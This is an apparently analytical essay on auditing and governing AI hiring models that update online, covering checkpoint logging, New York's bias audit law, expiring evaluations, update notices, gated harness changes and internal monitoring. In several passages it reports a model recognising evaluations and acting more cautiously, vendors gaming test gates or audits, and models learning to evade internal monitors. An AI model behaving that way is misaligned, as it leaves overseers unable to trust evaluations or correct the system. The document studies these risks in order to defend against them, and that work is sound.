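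Identifying model versions is still practical when a model updates online. Software can compute a hash for each checkpoint, a short code that changes if any weight changes, and record it next to every ranking. If someone complains in September about a rejection in March, investigators can look up the code, load the saved checkpoint and run the application again. They also need the instructions and settings used that day.

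Storage isn't much of an obstacle to keeping every checkpoint. A model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes, so a year's checkpoints, about 1,750 of them, take up 28 terabytes. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, keeping them all would cost $560 a month.

Deleting personal data is much harder. Suppose the vendor trains on an application on day 100, and the applicant asks for deletion on day 200. By then the vendor has released about 480 checkpoints that build on the day 100 training, and it would have to repeat 100 days of training to remove every trace of the application.

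*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, contrasts updating a model's weights with document retrieval. An operator can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

Saved checkpoints also preserve the applicant's influence, so the vendor can't promise both complete reconstruction and complete deletion. It could reduce the conflict by removing identifying details before training and deleting old checkpoints once the deadline for complaints has passed.

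### New York's yearly bias audit

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from screening applicants with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If the tool selects 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the ratio for women is 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but the city's law sets no minimum.

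The law doesn't require a new audit when the tool changes. Employers must publish a "distribution date", but NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) defines it as the date the employer began using the tool, so it would stay the same through all 1,750 checkpoints.

Auditors normally use records of real applicants. For a tool that updates, the advantage of these records is that they cover every checkpoint that ranked people during the period, while a laboratory test might cover only one. But the audit averages over all those checkpoints.

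Suppose the same number of men and women apply every month, and the tool always selects 40% of the men. It selects 38% of the women in each of the first eleven months and 26% in the twelfth. Over the year it selects 37% of the women, for an impact ratio of 0.925. The ratio for the twelfth month alone is 0.65, but the employer can rely on the annual ratio for another year.

When a tool scores applicants, updates during the year can hide a gap between groups. The auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median for the whole sample. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model gives every man 61 points and every woman 59 in the first half of the year, and that updated checkpoints give everyone ten points more in the second half. If half the men and half the women apply in each period, the median for the year lies between 61 and 69, so all the later applicants score above it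 and all the earlier ones score below it. Men and women therefore both have a scoring rate of 50%, and the impact ratio is a perfect 1.00.

Yet within each half of the year, every man outscored every woman, so an audit of either half alone would have found a ratio of zero for women.

Reporting results month by month would expose both problems. The law does not specify which period the data must cover, according to the city's official FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023). An audit that uses a limited period should explain why.

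Even much slower changes are already hard to track through published audits. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined 116 audits and struggled to interpret differences between the 2023 and 2024 results, because they had no version numbers or other information to show whether a tool had substantially changed. They couldn't find the date of first use in 86% of the audits, although employers must publish it. They recommend that every audit include a version number.

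Weak enforcement has probably mattered more than these flaws so far. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The New York State Comptroller's office found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. In its client alert *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement now that the department has a new commissioner and more staff, so the wording of the audit rule may soon matter more.

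### Duties that depend less on fixed weights

Local Law 144 doesn't require an employer to act on a bad audit, but the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection points out that discrimination law still applies. Applicants also keep their right to sue. If the tool unlawfully rejected women in March, the employer can be liable no matter which of that month's 149 checkpoints produced the rejections.

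Incident reporting works much the same when a model updates online, because the harm triggers the report. Logging becomes more valuable when the weights change often, since a log may be the only way to find out which checkpoint ranked a particular person.

These duties still depend on someone noticing the harm. An applicant who doesn't know how the tool ranked other people may have no reason to complain. Complaints can also fail to reach the department. DLA Piper reports that when the Comptroller's auditors called the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never got there.

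Finding the cause of harm also gets harder when a model updates online. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that harm might come from the original training, later learning or the interaction between them. Because liability comes after the damage, it can't replace testing for a tool that could harm thousands of people in a day.

### The argument that evaluations expire

The Oxford essay makes a general case against relying on one-off tests. Its example is a hypothetical coding assistant called CodeBot. The argument has five steps:

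1. Developers currently train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and deploy it.
2. The evaluation is informative about the deployed model because it is the same model that the evaluators tested.
3. A model that learns in service is never frozen. CodeBot's weights change when users accept, reject or correct its suggestions.
4. These changes can affect what the evaluators tested. CodeBot might learn about exploits from security researchers, or become less likely to refuse because many users who object to refusals have legitimate reasons. Its safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else.
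5. The evaluation therefore has a "half-life", and after enough learning it describes a different system.

A test result clearly applies only to the model that was tested. There is also good evidence that ordinary learning can weaken safety training, since Guo and colleagues found that 100 harmless examples could make a model comply with most harmful requests. But their result suggests that "half-life" is a misleading term, because it implies a steady decline that could be calculated, and the change in those models was abrupt. Cao and colleagues also found that the same training could have noticeably different effects when they changed only the random seed. Nobody can yet say that an evaluation stays valid for a given number of interactions, such as 10,000.

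The essay is less convincing when it argues that current legal frameworks, including the EU AI Act, implicitly assume a line between development and deployment. The Act's rules for general-purpose models cover the whole lifecycle, and its rules for high-risk systems include an exemption written for systems that keep learning. The essay also acknowledges that continual learning at scale hadn't arrived for frontier models in January 2026 and still seemed fairly far off.

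Continuous testing could also become part of what the model learns from. CodeBot might learn to recognize evaluators' systematic questions and behave more cautiously when it receives them. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping test conversations out of the training data, but a model can recognize tests even if it doesn't learn during deployment. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, Anthropic's researchers found signs inside the model that it had recognized some evaluations without saying so.

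### A fast series of versions

A developer could accept everything the essay says about CodeBot but deny that it applies to the hiring model, which doesn't change while it ranks applicants. The vendor tests each checkpoint before release, keeps it frozen for five hours, and saves it afterward, so the model in use is the one that was tested. On this view, the vendor is releasing ordinary versions very quickly, and the remaining problems are the cost and time of testing.

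This seems right for the hiring model, and it explains why only two of the eight requirements fail. The cost may also be manageable. If an automated test costs $200, testing every checkpoint costs $350,000 a year. A vendor that can't afford this could release one checkpoint a week and pay $10,400 a year. When a vendor runs many tests, some bad checkpoints will pass by luck unless it also limits errors across the whole series.

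The reply fails when there is too little evidence about each version. Suppose a million people a year apply through the tool. Each checkpoint ranks about 570 of them, enough to reveal a large difference in how it ranks men and women. But if the vendor gives each of 200 employers separate weights, there are 350,000 checkpoints a year, and each ranks about three people, too few to measure bias. At the same price, testing every checkpoint in the laboratory would cost $70 million a year. Pooling results across employers would help the vendor find common faults, but it could miss a bias that only one employer's copy had learned.

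The reply also fails if the weights change after every interaction, because no version lasts long enough to test. Even a test question could change the model if the system learned from it.

Slow outcomes make models hard to evaluate in hiring, as in medicine and lending. A test before release can check whether the model agrees with recruiters, but an employer may need a year to find out whether those recruiters judged candidates correctly.

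### Changes that leave the weights alone

Now suppose the vendor stops all learning and freezes the weights. An employer then adds a line to the tool's instructions telling it to prefer candidates without gaps in their work history. Applicants who took time off to care for children rank lower as a result, but the hash of the weights is unchanged, so a certificate tied to it still looks valid.

A stored note about past hires or access to a new search tool could have a similar effect. Such effects can be large. The coding agent, for example, refused far fewer harmful requests after it began to use its own stored strategies. The identifier in the log should therefore cover the whole configuration, including instructions, memory, documents, tools and settings.

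*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) examines how such changes affect the people who use and oversee a system. Update opacity occurs when expert users can't explain why a new version gives a different output from the previous one for the same input. The information they need may not exist, may be in a document that nobody has time to open, or may be too technical to use. The paper covers changes to data pipelines, thresholds and interfaces as well as to models.

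Its main example is a hypothetical tool that helps emergency doctors decide whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer them to a specialist center, or monitor them. After eight months, an upgrade to the hospitals' CT scanners changes the tool's input data, and the provider retrains the model to compensate. Overall performance improves slightly and stays within the assessed limits. But the tool now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and its advice changes in some borderline cases.

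Four days later, a doctor who doesn't know how the tool has changed monitors a patient who should have been transferred, and the patient deteriorates. The provider can show that the tool stayed within its limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change.

Ferrario and Hatherley don't want a notice for every update, because users would be overloaded. They propose that the provider track several measures of the system's performance, m, and notify users of an update at time tᵢ if

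Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε.

Here t₀ is the time of the original deployment, Δ is the distance between the two sets of measurements, and ε is a threshold chosen for the setting. In the stroke example, doctors would see a short banner linked to a comparison of old and new behavior, and auditors would get a full log. The hospital would also have to acknowledge the notice.

Suppose the hiring model's vendor tracks accuracy and the impact ratios for women and older applicants. Accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.81, the ratio for women falls from 0.95 to 0.92, and the ratio for older applicants falls from 0.90 to 0.84. The sizes of these changes add up to 0.01 + 0.03 + 0.06 = 0.10, which would trigger a notice if the threshold were 0.08.

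Comparing each checkpoint with the original catches slow changes, but it works poorly for a frequently updated model. Once the model has crossed the threshold, every later checkpoint that is still past it triggers another notice, and recruiters could get about five a day. If the model then drifts back toward its original behavior, they get no notice, even though they have just learned to expect the changed behavior. The vendor could fix both problems by measuring change from the last version it told users about. It should keep comparing with the original for its safety limits.

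### A gate around a credit agent

Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, proposes keeping an AI agent's weights fixed and letting it change only the surrounding software, or "harness", which consists of its instructions, its logic for using tools and the way its components fit together. Akhtyamov's reason is that an examiner can read a changed instruction but can't break a change in the weights into separate, named changes.

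The October 2026 experiment simulated a compliance check at a lender. The software flags a case if a person's name matches certain records, such as adverse press reports, and that person owns at least 25% of the company involved. Then the supervisor reinterprets the rule. Depending on the run, the ownership threshold rises, some kinds of match stop counting, or the threshold applies to stakes held through a chain of companies. Someone who owns 50% of a company that owns 40% of another effectively owns 20% of the second. Under each new interpretation, the old software flags too many cases.

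A program proposes changes to the harness, and a gate tests them on past cases. A change passes only if it clearly reduces the kind of error it targets and makes no more than 0.5% of previously correct decisions wrong. The gate writes a log entry before deploying a change. A hash links each entry to the previous one, so removing or reordering an entry breaks the chain.

| Result over 90 runs | With the gate | Without the gate |
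|---|---|---|
| Changes proposed | 7,449 | 5,353 |
| Changes admitted | 144 | 550 |
| Harmful changes admitted | 0 | 309 |
| Runs that ended with more than 10% of necessary flags missed | 0 | 49 |

The version without the gate still tested changes, but it accepted any that reduced the errors visible in recent cases. Analysts reviewed every flagged case but only 5% of cleared ones, so they saw all the false alarms and few of the missed flags. The program could therefore appear to improve by flagging fewer cases. In one group of ten runs, it ended up missing an average of 79.7% of necessary flags, while its false-alarm rate matched that of the correct software.

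Hiring has a similar problem, because an employer rarely finds out which rejected candidates would have done well. A ranking model that learns only from bad hires could start rejecting too many good candidates, and its measured results would still look good.

The gate also depended on people to interpret the new rule. When past cases kept their old labels, it rejected all 8,490 proposals, including the exactly correct one 470 times. Even with the right labels, it was too strict for the largest changes, and in the hardest setting it found the correct fix in only half the runs. Doubling the tolerance to 1% solved this without admitting any harmful changes.

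The gate's perfect record is weaker evidence than it looks, as Akhtyamov acknowledges. The simulation used artificial data and no language model, and the possible changes always included the right one. The cases used to check for harm came from the same stream as those the gate used, so a change that passed on one set would almost always pass on the other. The data didn't include characteristics such as sex or race, so the gate couldn't check for discrimination. Comparing the gated and ungated runs is more informative, because both used the same program to propose changes.

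The gate also controls only the company's own changes, so it can't stop an outside supplier from replacing the model.

### Possible replacements

#### Limits on drift from the tested version

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests requiring a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested. A model that drifted too far would automatically get a new evaluation. Medical-device makers already do something similar when they follow the FDA's advice to compare each update with the original.

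The main burden is supplying fresh test cases with known answers. A vendor could evade the limit by choosing measures on which its model hardly changes, or by resetting the baseline whenever the model gets close to the limit. An independent body should therefore approve the measures and any new baseline.

The essay also suggests storing safety behavior in a stable part of the model while another part learns. This would protect the stable weights, but the learning part could still change the model's answers.

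#### A gate for every checkpoint

Cursor and some of Trajectory's customers already use such gates. A gate suits the hiring model well because an automatic test can finish within five hours. The vendor has to pay for testing and loses some good updates that the gate rejects.

A vendor can game a gate by training on the test cases or by submitting many versions until one passes. Keeping the test cases secret and reporting only pass or fail makes this harder, but neither helps if the test measures the wrong thing, as the credit experiment showed.

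#### Saved versions with rollback

OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o by rolling back to an earlier one. For the hiring model, storing old checkpoints is cheap, but keeping them conflicts with deleting personal data, which is the bigger problem. Restoring an old checkpoint also doesn't correct the decisions the bad one made, so the vendor would have to use the log to find the applicants it rejected and rank them again.

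A vendor could leave embarrassing decisions out of the log. A chain of hashes reveals later tampering, but it can't show that an entry was true when it was written, and whoever controls the whole chain can rebuild it. Sending the latest hash to a regulator every day takes almost no effort and would expose a rebuilt chain.

#### Expiry dates on evaluations

New York's bias audits expire after a year, and the EU's code of practice has a six-month limit for the most capable models. Time limits are easy to check, but they don't guarantee that anyone repeats the evaluation. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups for only 13 of the 25 audit reports they had for 2023, though some employers may have stopped using the audited tools.

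A repeated audit may not contain new evidence, since some of the 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as earlier ones. A vendor could also release a cautious checkpoint shortly before a scheduled test and return to the old training afterward. Fresh data and some unannounced tests would make both tactics harder. A year between evaluations is also far too long for a model that changes every five hours.

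#### Continuous access for auditors

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place outside evaluators from several organizations inside the company. The evaluators would check safety practices and report incidents, with access to systems and data comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams.

A resident team could work for a company of Anthropic's size, but a small vendor of hiring software could hardly support one. The vendor could instead give an auditor remote access to its logs and let the auditor test any saved checkpoint. Either arrangement takes skilled staff time and exposes confidential data.

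A company could choose friendly auditors or steer them away from systems it doesn't want examined. Auditors also have to be good at finding problems. New York's department, for example, missed most of the potential problems the Comptroller found in the same documents.

#### Monitoring the model's internals

The Oxford essay compares ordinary evaluations to a driving test for a car that later modifies its own engine. Instead of repeating the whole test, monitors could check whether the brakes were still connected. For a language model, this would mean finding the internal mechanisms behind refusals and checking them after each update. These checks might be quick enough to run every time, and might detect a problem before the model's behavior changed. According to the essay, mature methods for tracking these mechanisms as a model learns don't yet exist.

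Anthropic has tried monitoring a model's internals. The tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used on Claude Opus 4.6 has two parts, both starting as copies of the model under study. One turns the model's internal activity into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. After an update, the developer would have to check that the tool still worked, which would add to the cost.

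Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic needs such methods because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but in December 2026 its interpretability team judged them not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

A monitor can also check the wrong mechanism. One that checked only whether a model recognized harmful requests would have missed the weakened refusals that Cao and colleagues found, because the retrained models still recognized such requests. If a developer trains a model to satisfy the monitor, the model may learn to avoid detection without changing its behavior. For now, internal monitoring is better used to trigger further tests than to prove that a new checkpoint is safe.
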